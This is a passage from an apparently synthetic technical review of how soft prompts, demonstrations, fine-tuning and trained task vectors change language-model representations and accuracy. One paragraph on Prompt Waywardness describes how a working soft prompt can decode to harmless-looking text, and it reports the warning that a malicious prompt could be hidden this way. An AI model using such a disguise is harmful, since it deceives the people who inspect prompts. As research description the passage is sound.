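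Adding the same vector at every position can still improve a model substantially. Sinii and colleagues trained one such vector at the last layer, and it closed more than half of the gap between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the fully trained model. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a vector in the same place closed only a modest part of the gap. The averaging test shows how one soft prompt works after training, but a differently trained intervention could get part of the same gain more simply.

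### Early attention and late separability

Zhang and colleagues found that response tokens attend to the maths prompt mainly in early layers with full attention. The design of GPT-OSS partly explains this. Its full-attention layers alternate with layers that cover only the 128 most recent tokens (*Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode*, 2026). The soft prompt sits at the start of the context, so tokens beyond the opening of the response can't attend to it in half of the layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) gives the same explanation for why attention to the first token alternates in strength in GPT-OSS. The architecture doesn't explain why the early full-attention layers matter more than the later ones.

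Soft prompts for other models show a similar pattern. In *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption*, Fan, Xie and colleagues (2025) multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, which indicates how much a small change in that weight would affect the loss. By this measure, information flow from the soft prompt to the question and the written reasoning peaked between layers 2 and 10.

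Fan and colleagues also compared 50 correct answers with 50 incorrect ones and found that the later steps of incorrect answers relied more on the soft prompt in the last layer. Hard questions could cause both the errors and the reliance, so this doesn't show that attending to the prompt is harmful. But when they detected this pattern and weakened the prompt for those questions, accuracy was 4 to 8% higher than with ordinary soft prompts. A prompt that helps at the start of a solution may interfere with later steps.

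Early attention to the prompt is compatible with the emotion task, where Kirsanov and colleagues saw soft prompts raise class separability only in later layers, because information from the prompt can reach certain positions several layers before it helps separate the classes. Suppose the final colon in the emotion task attends to the soft prompt in layer 5 and receives a vector that marks the answer as an emotion. The colon may hold little information about the sentence by then, so its representations for Joy and Fear sentences would be no further apart than before. The vector stays in the residual stream and changes the colon's queries in later layers. A head in layer 20 might then attend more strongly to "not prepared to handle", and the Fear sentences would separate from the rest only in that layer.

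In this account, the information enters the last position early, and separability rises late. The flat capacity curve for the sentence itself in the early and middle layers also fits the masking result, because the maths prompt works mainly without changing how the model encodes the question. However, neither study tested both the early transfer and the late rise on the same prompt. Blocking the colon's attention to the emotion prompt from layer 10 upwards would test them together. If accuracy and late-layer capacity stayed high, the late rise would be a delayed effect of information the colon received before layer 10.

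### Why the nearest word is a poor guide

In 2021, Lester and colleagues tried to read soft prompts by replacing each vector with the nearest word, which is possible because the vectors are in the same space as word embeddings. Some of the words were related to the task, but the resulting text made little sense.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the method fails even when the text does make sense. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large with an extra term in the loss:

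task loss + γ · (squared distance between the prompt and the embeddings of a chosen text)

The 62 chosen texts, which included instructions for other tasks and random sentences, had nothing to do with the task. With γ = 0.01, prompts for classifying film reviews reached 91.9% accuracy, compared with 92.4% without the extra term, and their nearest words matched the chosen text almost perfectly. Across five datasets, the average relative loss of accuracy was below 2%. The method worked less well with very short prompts, and larger models made it easier. A prompt that performs one task can therefore decode to an instruction for another, and Khashabi and colleagues warn that someone could hide a malicious prompt behind harmless words.

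They constructed these mismatches on purpose, but ordinary training also produces soft prompts whose nearest words are uninformative. Zhang and colleagues found that, in soft prompts for six models, between 84% and 100% of the vectors still had their starting token as the nearest word. But in five of the models, the vectors had turned far from that token, with a median cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.34.

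Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Word embeddings aren't random, but a trained soft prompt vector with a similarity of 0.3 to its starting token can still easily be closer to that token than to any other word. Most of the vector then points in directions that don't correspond to any single word.

GPT-OSS was the exception. Its vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to their starting tokens, an angle of less than three degrees, though they may have changed more than this suggests because cosine similarity ignores length. A prompt that closes 86.8% of the divergence can therefore point in almost the same direction as random tokens that close 2%. Zhang and colleagues chose this model's maths prompt for their detailed analysis, so that analysis covers the least typical of the six prompts, at least in its geometry.

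Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, studied the shape of soft prompts instead of interpreting them as words. They linked vectors that lay within a certain distance of each other, then increased that distance until all the vectors were connected. The average distance at which separate groups merged had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy on maths problems. But the vectors start close together and move apart during training, while accuracy rises, so the correlation could simply reflect how far training had progressed, and it doesn't show what a prompt does.

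### Turning soft prompts into words

More recent methods use the language model itself to interpret the prompt. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) recorded the hidden states at the soft prompt's positions in one layer. They inserted these states into a second context, after several descriptions of other tasks, and let the model continue. For a soft prompt trained to classify news articles, one output was "Sports? Technology? Business? World?", which lists the four correct labels. The model's descriptions generally improved as the soft prompt's accuracy rose.

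This method, called InSPEcT, can also expose unwanted shortcuts. Ramati and colleagues trained prompts on SNLI, a dataset where some words happen to appear more often with certain answers. When such words appeared in the descriptions, the model's predictions tended to be biased towards the corresponding answers. With most choices of layers, though, InSPEcT produces nonsense.

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to translate soft prompts into written task descriptions. For training, they made soft prompts of 20 vectors for 539 language tasks and paired each with a description of its task. To test the translator, they translated soft prompts for 96 new tasks and used the translations as ordinary instructions. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the model's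 output shares with the reference answer in the same order.

| Prompt given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Soft prompt | About 0.7 |
| Translation of the soft prompt | 0.22 |
| Original task description (on the training tasks) | 0.24 |

The translations keep 32% of the soft prompt's performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT. The original descriptions do only slightly better than the translations, so even a perfect translator trained on such descriptions would keep only about a third. Much of the remaining gap must come from things the descriptions leave out, such as the exact form of the answers. A soft prompt can learn this form from hundreds of examples, and matching it raises the ROUGE-L score.

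The 32% is also a share of the total score, not of the improvement, so it isn't comparable with Zhang and colleagues' recovery figures. About 84% of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task. Some were badly wrong. For example, a soft prompt for rating film reviews was translated as one for recognising invitations and retweets.

Kongsomjit and colleagues point out that their translator learns to name the task but not the method a soft prompt uses to solve it. For the GPT-OSS prompt, such a translator would at best produce something like "solve the maths problem", which the student already does. The training descriptions never include the interesting part, which is when to stop and check.

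Words can work much better for simple behaviours. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained a single vector for Gemma 3 4B and used it as a new word in requests for a certain kind of answer. They then asked the model what the word meant and put its explanation in the word's place. These are the shares of the intended change in behaviour that each version produced:

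| Behaviour | Trained word | Model's long explanation | Model's first synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of a single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of seven behaviours | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The explanations worked well for behaviours that are easy to name but poorly for the use of "like", where the target was a frequency (9% of all words). The maths prompt resembles this case because it has to match the teacher's probabilities at thousands of positions. This may explain why short instructions did so badly by that measure. It doesn't imply that soft prompts in general can't be put into words.

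Some synonyms that a model gives for a trained word work for reasons people wouldn't guess. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the word trained to produce single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A model's description of a soft prompt also depends on how the question is asked. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, a model asked about a soft prompt on its own usually named the space token from which training had started. In a simple arithmetic test, the model could describe the prompt reliably, and often exactly, when the question included the prompt's training context.

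*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that trains a soft prompt in the system message, tells the model to repeat its system prompt, and then searches sentence by sentence for the wording with the lowest loss on the training data. Running such a search on the teacher's maths answers would be a far stronger test of whether words can replace the soft prompt than trying three handwritten instructions.

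### Four prompts at once

Zhang and colleagues also combined soft prompts by placing them one after another. They trained four prompts of 256 vectors each for the same 4-billion-weight student, with one teacher each for mathematics, programming, science and instruction following. With all four prompts in the context, the student's average score across these areas rose from 50.41 to 67.83. Retraining the student's weights with all four teachers (multi-teacher on-policy distillation, or MOPD) gave an average of 67.79.

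This is surprising, because each prompt was trained alone. When prompts are combined, the vectors of a later prompt can attend to those of earlier ones, which changes the states that the question and response attend to at the later prompt's positions. To prepare the prompts for this, Zhang and colleagues put 128 to 256 tokens of other text before the soft prompt in half of the training examples. This raised the combined average from 64.50 to 66.60, and a different optimiser raised it further.

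The prompts also affect scores outside their own fields. Removing the maths prompt from the combination lowered the science score by 6.54 points but raised the programming score by 1.87. Removing the instruction-following prompt lowered the instruction-following score by 12.88 points. The masking and averaging tests cover only a single prompt, so they can't show how several prompts share the model's attention.

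The four prompts also helped on benchmarks outside the fields they were trained for:

| Benchmark | Student | With four soft prompts | With MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing only unsafe requests (XSTest) | 80.4 | 88.2 | 84.2 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 64.6 | 64.2 | 61.0 |
| Calling software tools (BFCL) | 47.6 | 55.6 | 49.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 31.5 | 33.5 | 31.9 |
| Hard reasoning (BBEH) | 11.1 | 25.8 | 23.9 |
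| Questions about finance (FinQA) | 66.3 | 72.5 | 70.8 |
| Average | 50.3 | 56.6 | 53.5 |

In the classification experiments, by contrast, a soft prompt for one task made the labels of unrelated tasks harder to separate. Topic and emotion are independent properties of a sentence, and the model can discard one when its answer depends only on the other. But hard reasoning and questions about finance draw on the same skills as mathematics and science, so a prompt that improves those skills should help with both. The gains were smallest on general knowledge and truthfulness, where careful reasoning helps less.

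A benchmark score also can't show whether the model has lost information that the benchmark doesn't need. The maths prompt might well make a text's topic or tone harder to decode from the final states without affecting any answers about finance. The classification result doesn't establish that a soft prompt damages an ability, because Kirsanov and colleagues measured the unrelated labels while the model was doing a different task. A more direct test would be to keep the emotion prompt in the context, ask the model for the topic, and see whether its answers get worse.

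## Whether the examples or the training makes the difference

In Kirsanov and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations put example sentences in the context, whereas a soft prompt is trained by gradient descent and adds no example sentences. Either difference could explain why only demonstrations produce the peak in sentence-level capacity near layer 12. The soft prompts also learned from far more labelled sentences than the demonstrations contained.

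### Four combinations of examples and training

*Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* comes close to varying one factor at a time, because every method in it gets the same examples. One of its benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard, has 23 difficult reasoning tasks. Each prompt includes a written instruction, and there are ten examples per task. With Llama 3 8B, this gives all four combinations:

| | No training | Trained soft prompt |
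|---|---|---|
| No examples in the context | Instruction alone: 40.9% | 32 vectors: 50.8% |
| Examples in the context | Ten demonstrations: 50.4% | Vectors that start as the demonstrations: 56.3% |

The ten examples help about equally as demonstrations or as training data for gradient descent. Using them both ways gains 15.4 points, less than the 19.4-point sum of the separate gains, so the two benefits partly overlap. The overlap is smaller on a set of coloured-grid puzzles, where demonstrations gain 12.3 points, training gains 11.0, and both together gain 21.5.

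The last cell of the table isn't quite a soft prompt placed next to demonstrations. There, the embeddings of the demonstrations are the soft prompt, and training modifies them. While training on one example, the method hides that example's own vectors, because the model could otherwise copy the answer. With equally many vectors that started as random tokens, accuracy was only 47.5%. (An instruction can serve as the starting point too, as *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) describes.)

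These results are accuracies, and the model could reach the same accuracy through different internal processing. Most studies of that processing compare demonstrations with fine-tuning, which trains the weights and needs no prefix.

### Fine-tuning instead of demonstrations

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects with the answers A to D. They recorded the last-token states for about 9,200 questions, with up to five demonstrations or after fine-tuning with LoRA. At each layer, an algorithm grouped the states into clusters without using any labels. To compare the clusters with the subjects or the answers, they used the adjusted Rand index:

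ARI = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement is the share of question pairs that both groupings put together or both keep apart. If two groupings agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 60%, the index is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

| | Match with subjects, early layers, five demonstrations | Match with answers, late layers, five demonstrations | Match with answers, late layers, fine-tuned | Accuracy, demonstrations / fine-tuned |
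|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | Below 0.05 | 0.25 | 65.1% / 64.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | Below 0.05 | 0.20 | 62.1% / 59.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.45 | 78.5% / 79.0% |

Without demonstrations, the match with subjects stayed below 0.27, and the early layers were similarly mixed after fine-tuning. So in the two smaller models, demonstrations organise the early layers by subject, while fine-tuning organises the late layers by answer.

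However, the subject clusters may come only from shared demonstrations. Doimo and colleagues took their demonstrations from a part of MMLU with exactly five questions per subject. If the demonstrations match the subject of the query, as is usual on this benchmark, all the astronomy questions share the same five examples in some order. The last position attends to those examples, so its states could cluster by subject even if the query itself contributed nothing. Using demonstrations from a different subject would test this. The peak that Kirsanov and colleagues found doesn't have this problem, because their demonstrations cover the labels evenly and the peak appears in the states of the sentence itself.

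More distinct answer clusters do not necessarily mean better answers either. Doimo and colleagues explain that clusters become more distinct when a model is more confident, because its states move away from the boundaries between answers. Moving farther from a boundary does not change the answer. Their fine-tuned Llama 3 8B got 94.8% of its training questions right but 64.8% of new ones, so it had clearly overfitted, which often makes a model overconfident.

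Another comparison gave contradictory results. Janapati and Ji (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, measured the intrinsic dimension of the last-token states, which estimates in how many independent directions the states vary locally. For each state, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If a share F of the states have a ratio of at most μ, the dimension is

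d = −ln(1 − F) / ln μ

The dimension is 1 if half the ratios are below 2, and about 10 if half are below 1.07. The ratios are closer to 1 in higher dimensions because a point's nearest neighbours are almost equally far away.

Across four models and eight datasets, intrinsic dimension averaged over the layers was about 13 higher with five demonstrations in the prompt than after fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models stayed within one dimension of the original model on average. Llama 3 8B on MMLU followed this pattern, but Doimo and colleagues had found that fine-tuning raised the dimension more than demonstrations did for the same model and benchmark. At the layer where the dimension peaked, they measured 14 without demonstrations, 16.5 with five demonstrations and 21 after fine-tuning.

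Janapati and Ji point out the conflict but don't explain it. One likely cause is that they drew new demonstrations at random for every question. The last-token states then vary with the demonstrations as well as the question, which could raise their dimension. Using the same five demonstrations for every question would remove this effect. They also fine-tuned for fewer passes through the data, and they found that the dimension usually rises as fine-tuning continues. Doimo and colleagues used the 16th and 32nd neighbours, which measures the dimension at a coarser scale. Until someone separates these influences, intrinsic dimension is weak evidence about whether the examples or the training makes the difference.

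Both studies do find that fine-tuning changes the later layers most, even though they applied LoRA throughout the network. Later work supports this. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the CKA similarity between original and fine-tuned states was lowest, at 0.7 to 0.9, in roughly the last tenth of the layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports a sharp change near the output.

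In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) controlled for the data by fine-tuning models on the same examples they used as demonstrations. They then compared the attention layers' outputs at the answer positions under the two methods. The outputs were most similar in the first and last layers and differed most in the middle layers. This doesn't fit a simple division in which demonstrations change the early layers and training changes the late ones.

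### Training a single internal vector

Fine-tuning can change every layer at once. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained something much smaller, a single vector θ that they added to the residual stream. They kept the model's weights frozen and used gradient descent to minimise

−log p(y | x, θ)

where x is an input without demonstrations and y is its correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, θ has 4,096 numbers, as many as a soft prompt of one vector. They compared it with two kinds of vector extracted from demonstrations: the function vectors of Todd and colleagues, and the difference between the last-token states with and without demonstrations. These are average accuracies on seven tasks, including capital cities, antonyms and film reviews, with the vector added at layer 16:

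| Where the vector goes | State difference | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last position | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five positions, one vector each | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Last position, with eight demonstrations in the context | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

With eight demonstrations and no vector, the model reached just under 80% accuracy. The trained vector alone did better, and adding the demonstrations raised its accuracy by only about one point. Some of its lead over the extracted vectors is unsurprising, since training optimises it for almost exactly what the test measures.

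In a prompt like "I like this movie. Sentiment:", a vector added at the final colon can't change how the model encodes the review, because causal masking stops the earlier words from attending to it. The trained vector still outperforms demonstrations, so the model can do well on these tasks without the improved sentence-level states that demonstrations produce. These tasks are fairly easy, though, and a harder one might depend more on how the model encodes the input.

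Yang and colleagues looked at the attention heads in later layers to find out how the vector θ works. When a head attends to the position with the vector, it adds a multiple of θVO to the residual stream, where V and O are the head's frozen matrices. They summed θVO over all later heads, scaled the sum to the length of θ, and substituted it for θ. This restored much of the accuracy gain. Doing the same with the MLPs restored much less.

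They then ranked the heads by how much a small change in each head's output would affect the probability of the right answer. Removing the top 10% of heads reduced accuracy far more than removing a random 10%. Many of these heads are in the layers immediately after the vector, and a second group is near the output. The top heads attend less than other heads to the first token and more to the last few positions.

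A vector trained for layer 24 decodes to words related to the task, while one trained for layer 8 decodes to unrelated words. Yang and colleagues fitted a matrix W that predicts the vector's effect on the final state, then split W into a rotation and a stretch. The layers after an early vector mostly rotate it towards the unembedding vectors of the labels, so its alignment with the readout only becomes visible several layers later. A late vector already points roughly in that direction, and the remaining layers mostly change its length.

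Trained vectors also seem closely tied to the words used as answers. A vector trained on SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, scored 46.2% on RTE, a similar task with the same answers, "true" and "false", and 0% on film reviews. Yang and colleagues count the RTE result as transfer. But guessing between the two answers would be right about half the time, so perhaps only the answer words carried over.

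Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, combined extraction with training. For each layer ℓ they built the vector

v_ℓ = Σⱼ ωₗⱼ āₗⱼ

where āₗⱼ is the average output of head j in that layer on prompts with demonstrations. Gradient descent sets only the weights ωₗⱼ, one for each of GPT-J's 448 heads. The directions therefore come from demonstrations, and training chooses the proportions. Without examples in the context, this worked better than a function vector on most tasks:

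| Task | GPT-J alone | Function vector | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.0% | 30.1% | 46.9% |
| English to French | 0.0% | 23.4% | 53.5% |
| Product to company | 0.0% | 29.3% | 66.4% |
| Film review sentiment | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.9% |

The heads' outputs evidently contain more usable information about the task than an unweighted sum of a few heads captures. Part of the gain may also come from adding a vector at every layer, since a function vector is added at only one.

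Saglam and colleagues think their vectors work by bringing the final state close to that of a model that learns well from its context. They tested this on small transformers that predict the values of mathematical functions and fail on prompts longer than those in training. In linear regression, the trained weights reduced the divergence between the failing and the working model's final states from 1.10 to 0.30. But almost any method that restores the right predictions should make the final states more similar, so this reduction doesn't show where in the network the repair happens.

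### Soft prompts next to demonstrations

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Does In-Context Learning Help Prompt Tuning?*, placed a real demonstration between a soft prompt and the input. For every input, they retrieved the most similar training example, and they trained the soft prompt with these demonstrations present. Two of the five tasks turn tables or other structured data into text (ToTTo and DART), and Logic2Text does the same for logical statements. Spider asks for database queries and MTOP for formal versions of spoken commands. These are the scores for BLOOM-1.1B with 25 trained vectors, with the variation between runs:

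| Task | One random demonstration | One retrieved demonstration | Soft prompt | Soft prompt and retrieved demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | 5.8 | 35.1 | 36.3 ± 0.3 | 47.1 ± 0.2 |
| DART | 8.3 | 23.9 | 41.2 ± 0.9 | 41.4 ± 0.1 |
| Spider | 0.4 | 3.9 | 35.5 ± 1.6 | 33.2 ± 1.1 |
| MTOP | 0.0 | 18.5 | 25.2 ± 16.4 | 62.6 ± 0.7 |
| Logic2Text | 37.6 | 70.1 | 87.6 ± 1.5 | 86.4 ± 1.1 |

A trained soft prompt clearly outperforms one demonstration on four of the five tasks. Adding the demonstration to the soft prompt helps a lot on ToTTo and MTOP but makes little difference on the other three. The benefit depends on how similar the retrieved example is to the input. In ToTTo, over 85% of the test inputs have a very similar training example, often about the same subject, and the model can copy its output and change the names and numbers. The demonstration then supplies text for the answer,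 which is different from conveying the task or changing how the model encodes the input.

Sun and colleagues also found that adding demonstrations made soft prompts less variable for BLOOM, especially on MTOP. They describe this effect as consistent, but for GPT-2 XL on MTOP the variation rose from 5.6 to 14.9. *Context Tuning* reports smaller reductions. On BIG-Bench Hard, the standard deviation was 1.6 points for ordinary soft prompts and 1.0 for those that started as demonstrations.

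Adding a demonstration after training a soft prompt can hurt performance. When Sun and colleagues trained a soft prompt without demonstrations and then added a demonstration, the score fell from 35.6 to 18.3 on Spider but rose from 12.9 to 31.9 on MTOP. They also write that combining a soft prompt for one task with a demonstration of another often beats the demonstration alone, but in their results it did so in 8 of 20 combinations, and never when the demonstration came from Spider. The model therefore doesn't simply add together separate information from the soft prompt and the demonstration.

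### Do examples act early and training late?

The pattern describes fairly well where ordinary fine-tuning makes its largest changes, but it describes less well where each method has its effect.

Demonstrations also have large effects in the late layers. They gave the highest last-token capacity in Kirsanov and colleagues' comparison, and in Llama 3 70B they produced answer clusters almost as clear as those from fine-tuning. Doimo and colleagues say the two methods converge as models become larger and more accurate. If so, the contrast between them may be partly a feature of weaker models.

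Training can act early. Yang and colleagues' vectors worked best when added in the early layers, and Zhang and colleagues found that tokens attend to a trained soft prompt mainly in early layers. Even in Doimo and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, only about half of a question's nearest neighbours were the same as in the original model already at layer 13, and by layer 17 this had fallen to about 30%.

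A late change may also depend on an early one. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) joins the early layers of an original or fine-tuned model to the late layers of either, to test whether the new late layers can produce the new behaviour with the old early layers. After training on a new cue, the late layers depended more on receiving states from their own model's early layers, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. A small early change can therefore be essential even if nearly all the measured difference appears near the output.

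The evidence better supports the narrower claim that training a model only to give the right answers doesn't usually create the early organisation that examples in the context create. This may be because the loss rewards only the final answer. Gradient descent might well produce a better encoding of the sentence if the loss rewarded one.

### A soft prompt trained to imitate demonstrations

Mishra and colleagues tested a version of this idea with trainable weights. They ran a model with demonstrations and recorded the outputs of its attention layers at the positions of the response. Then they removed the demonstrations and trained a LoRA to reproduce those outputs. In some runs they followed this with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. With four examples, Qwen3-4B-Base reached these accuracies:

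| Task | Demonstrations | Fine-tuning | Imitation | Imitation, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 85.4% | 65.2% | 82.7% | 90.4% |
| True-or-false questions (StrategyQA) | 66.0% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.4% | 70.9% | 77.4% | 73.6% |
| Written science answers (SciQ) | 37.5% | 35.0% | 6.9% | 40.8% |

On three of these tasks, imitation alone nearly matched or exceeded the accuracy with demonstrations, so gradient descent can reproduce much of the demonstrations' effect. The weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning were almost orthogonal to those from imitation. Fine-tuning alone didn't reach the same solutions in these runs, but that doesn't establish Mishra and colleagues' stronger conclusion that it practically can't.

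They leave soft prompts to future work, and their loss doesn't cover the content tokens. Zhang and colleagues did train soft prompts to imitate another model, but on the text of its responses, not on its hidden states. The experiment that would separate the two factors is to train a soft prompt P on the states that a fixed set of forty demonstrations D produces in the sentence itself. With h(P) and h(D) for the state of a content token at one layer after each prefix, the loss would be the average over sentences, content tokens and layers of

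‖h(P) − h(D)‖² / ‖h(D)‖²

The division stops the late layers, where the vectors tend to be longer, from dominating the loss. The length of P matters because if P has as many vectors as the demonstrations have tokens, it can copy their embeddings and bring the loss to zero, which would prove nothing. A useful test would use perhaps 5, 20 and 100 vectors, start them all as copies of "Category", as Kirsanov and colleagues did, and measure capacity on new sentences.

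If a soft prompt of five vectors reproduced the peak near layer 12, the peak's absence from ordinary soft prompts would be due to the training loss rather than a limit on what a short soft prompt can do. One could then continue training on the emotion labels to see whether the peak survives and whether accuracy exceeds that of an ordinary soft prompt. If the soft prompt reproduced the peak but accuracy didn't improve, the early reorganisation would probably be a by-product of having examples in the context.

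A failure would be harder to interpret, because gradient descent might miss a solution that exists. Starting from the forty demonstrations and removing vectors a few at a time would help show whether the search missed a solution or none exists. The experiment also needs a soft prompt trained to imitate the effect of equally long but unrelated text. If that prompt produced the same peak, the examples wouldn't be responsible for it.

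## Prompts as evidence and prompts as optimised inputs

The prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA →" fits two tasks, naming a country's capital and naming its largest city. The pairs "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" fit only the second, because neither city is a capital. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) uses these examples to show how demonstrations narrow down the task.

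*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of prompting on the same idea. In this theory, demonstrations change a model's predictions because they are evidence about the task. A soft prompt doesn't have to be evidence of anything, because gradient descent optimises its vectors for their effect on the model's internal state. That effect may be one that no sequence of tokens can produce.

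### Training on many tasks

Suppose each training step draws a task at random, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the model's weights to make the sequence more probable. The model is never given the name of the task. The lowest possible average loss then belongs to a predictor that weights every task by how well it fits the context:

p(next token | context) = Σ over tasks of p(next token | task, context) · p(task | context)

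The last factor is the posterior, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the task's prior probability times the probability of the context under that task. "Japan → Tokyo" is equally likely under both readings, so it leaves their odds unchanged, while "Australia → Sydney" practically rules out capitals. A flexible enough network trained to convergence approximates this predictor, and its weights stay fixed while it processes the context. Genewein and colleagues argue that language models go through such training implicitly, because their training text comes from many different sources.

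### Six tosses and a bias of 0.2

Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on coin tosses, where they could calculate the best possible prediction exactly. A coin's bias is its probability of landing heads. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is

(1 + h) / (2 + n)

Now try to convey a bias of 0.2 with a prefix of six tosses:

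| Heads in the prefix | Predicted probability of heads | After one more head | After one more tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.444 | 0.333 |

Six tosses are too little evidence to fix the prediction at 0.2. No six-toss prefix gives that value, and matching it once wouldn't be enough, because the prediction for a coin with a known bias of 0.2 should stay at 0.2 whatever the later tosses are. A prefix of three tails gives exactly 1/5, but a single head then moves the prediction to 2/6. A prefix of 98 tosses with 19 heads comes close to fixing the prediction, since one more head moves it only from 0.2 to 0.208.

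The experiments used a transformer with one attention layer and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes one token at a time and keeps a running state. Genewein and colleagues trained both on sequences of 100 tosses, each from a coin with a random bias. They then looked for the prefix of length 6 that gave the lowest loss on a coin with a bias of 0.2, using four methods:

| Method | What each of the six positions can hold |
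|---|---|
| Hard tokens | Heads or tails |
| Simplex prefix | A blend of the two, such as 20% heads and 80% tails |
| Real prefix | Any two numbers in place of the codes for heads and tails |
| Soft prompt | Any vector of 128 numbers in the embedding space |

For comparison, they also trained weights in five ways: only the embedding layer, only the output layer, both of these layers, all the weights, or a LoRA (in the transformer only). They scored each method by its regret, which is its total loss minus that of a predictor given the coin's bias.

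With a soft prompt, both networks reached the optimum for the single coin, which no other prefix method achieved. Most of the weight-training methods also performed very well. The search for hard tokens tried all 64 possible sequences and kept the best, so the soft prompt's advantage over hard tokens doesn't come from more data.

The attention formula suggests how six vectors could do more than six tosses. Imagine a head that gives every toss a weight of 1 and copies a value of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the prefix has a total weight of P and an average value of v, the head's output after n further tosses is

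(P · v + h) / (P + n)

The weight P acts as a number of tosses. Six ordinary tosses contribute a weight of 6, but six trained vectors could contribute 1,000. Suppose the vectors' average value is 0.2 and a run of 50 tosses happens by chance to contain 20 heads. The output is then 220/1,050, or 0.21. After a prefix of six real tosses with one head, the best prediction would have risen to 22/58, or 0.38. In this illustration, the soft prompt works by receiving nearly all of the attention, which does no harm because the coin is known and the tosses add no information about it.

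### Why two coins are harder than one

In the next test, the coin had a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. After h heads and t tails, the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin are 4 to the power of h − t. The best predictions differ a lot from those of the pretrained model:

| Tosses so far | Any bias equally likely | Bias of 0.2 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 heads | 0.75 | 0.76 |
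| 6 heads, 4 tails | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 10 heads | 0.92 | 0.80 |

To produce the right-hand column, a prefix would have to leave the pretrained model with a posterior that has two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8. No sequence of tosses can do this, because after k heads and m tails, the posterior for a bias θ is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ᵐ. Its logarithm, k log θ + m log(1 − θ), is a sum of two curves that both bend downwards everywhere, so it has only one peak. Three heads and three tails put the peak at 0.5, a bias that neither coin has, and more tosses only make the peak narrower.

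None of the four prefix methods reached the optimum in either network. The soft prompt came closest, and lengthening it from 6 to 25 vectors helped only slightly. Training all the weights reached the optimum in both networks. Training a LoRA also reached it in the transformer, as did two of the methods that train the embedding or output layers in the LSTM.

The proof applies only to sequences of real tosses, so the soft prompt's failure is an experimental result. Genewein and colleagues write that the theoretical limits still apply to soft prompts, but the theory doesn't establish this. The failure is consistent with Petrov and colleagues' finding that training a prefix can more easily draw out skills a model already has than give it new ones.

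The argument also depends on the prior. If pretraining had included only two kinds of coin, a prefix with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both possibilities open. Similarly, "Japan → Tokyo" fits both the capital task and the largest-city task. A language model's training covers many distinct tasks, so its prior probably has many peaks, and some prompts can leave several tasks plausible. More generally, typical evidence narrows the range of plausible tasks, and Genewein and colleagues show that a prompt has to be unusual to widen it.

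### Activations that no tosses produce

Genewein and colleagues plotted the networks' internal states in two dimensions, using the output of the attention block for the transformer. Without a trained prefix, one dimension followed the number of tosses and the other followed the ratio of heads to tails. With a soft prompt, the transformer's states lay clearly outside the region that ordinary sequences reach. They still developed stably as more tosses came in, and predictions for the single coin remained good up to 200 tosses, four times the length used for tuning.

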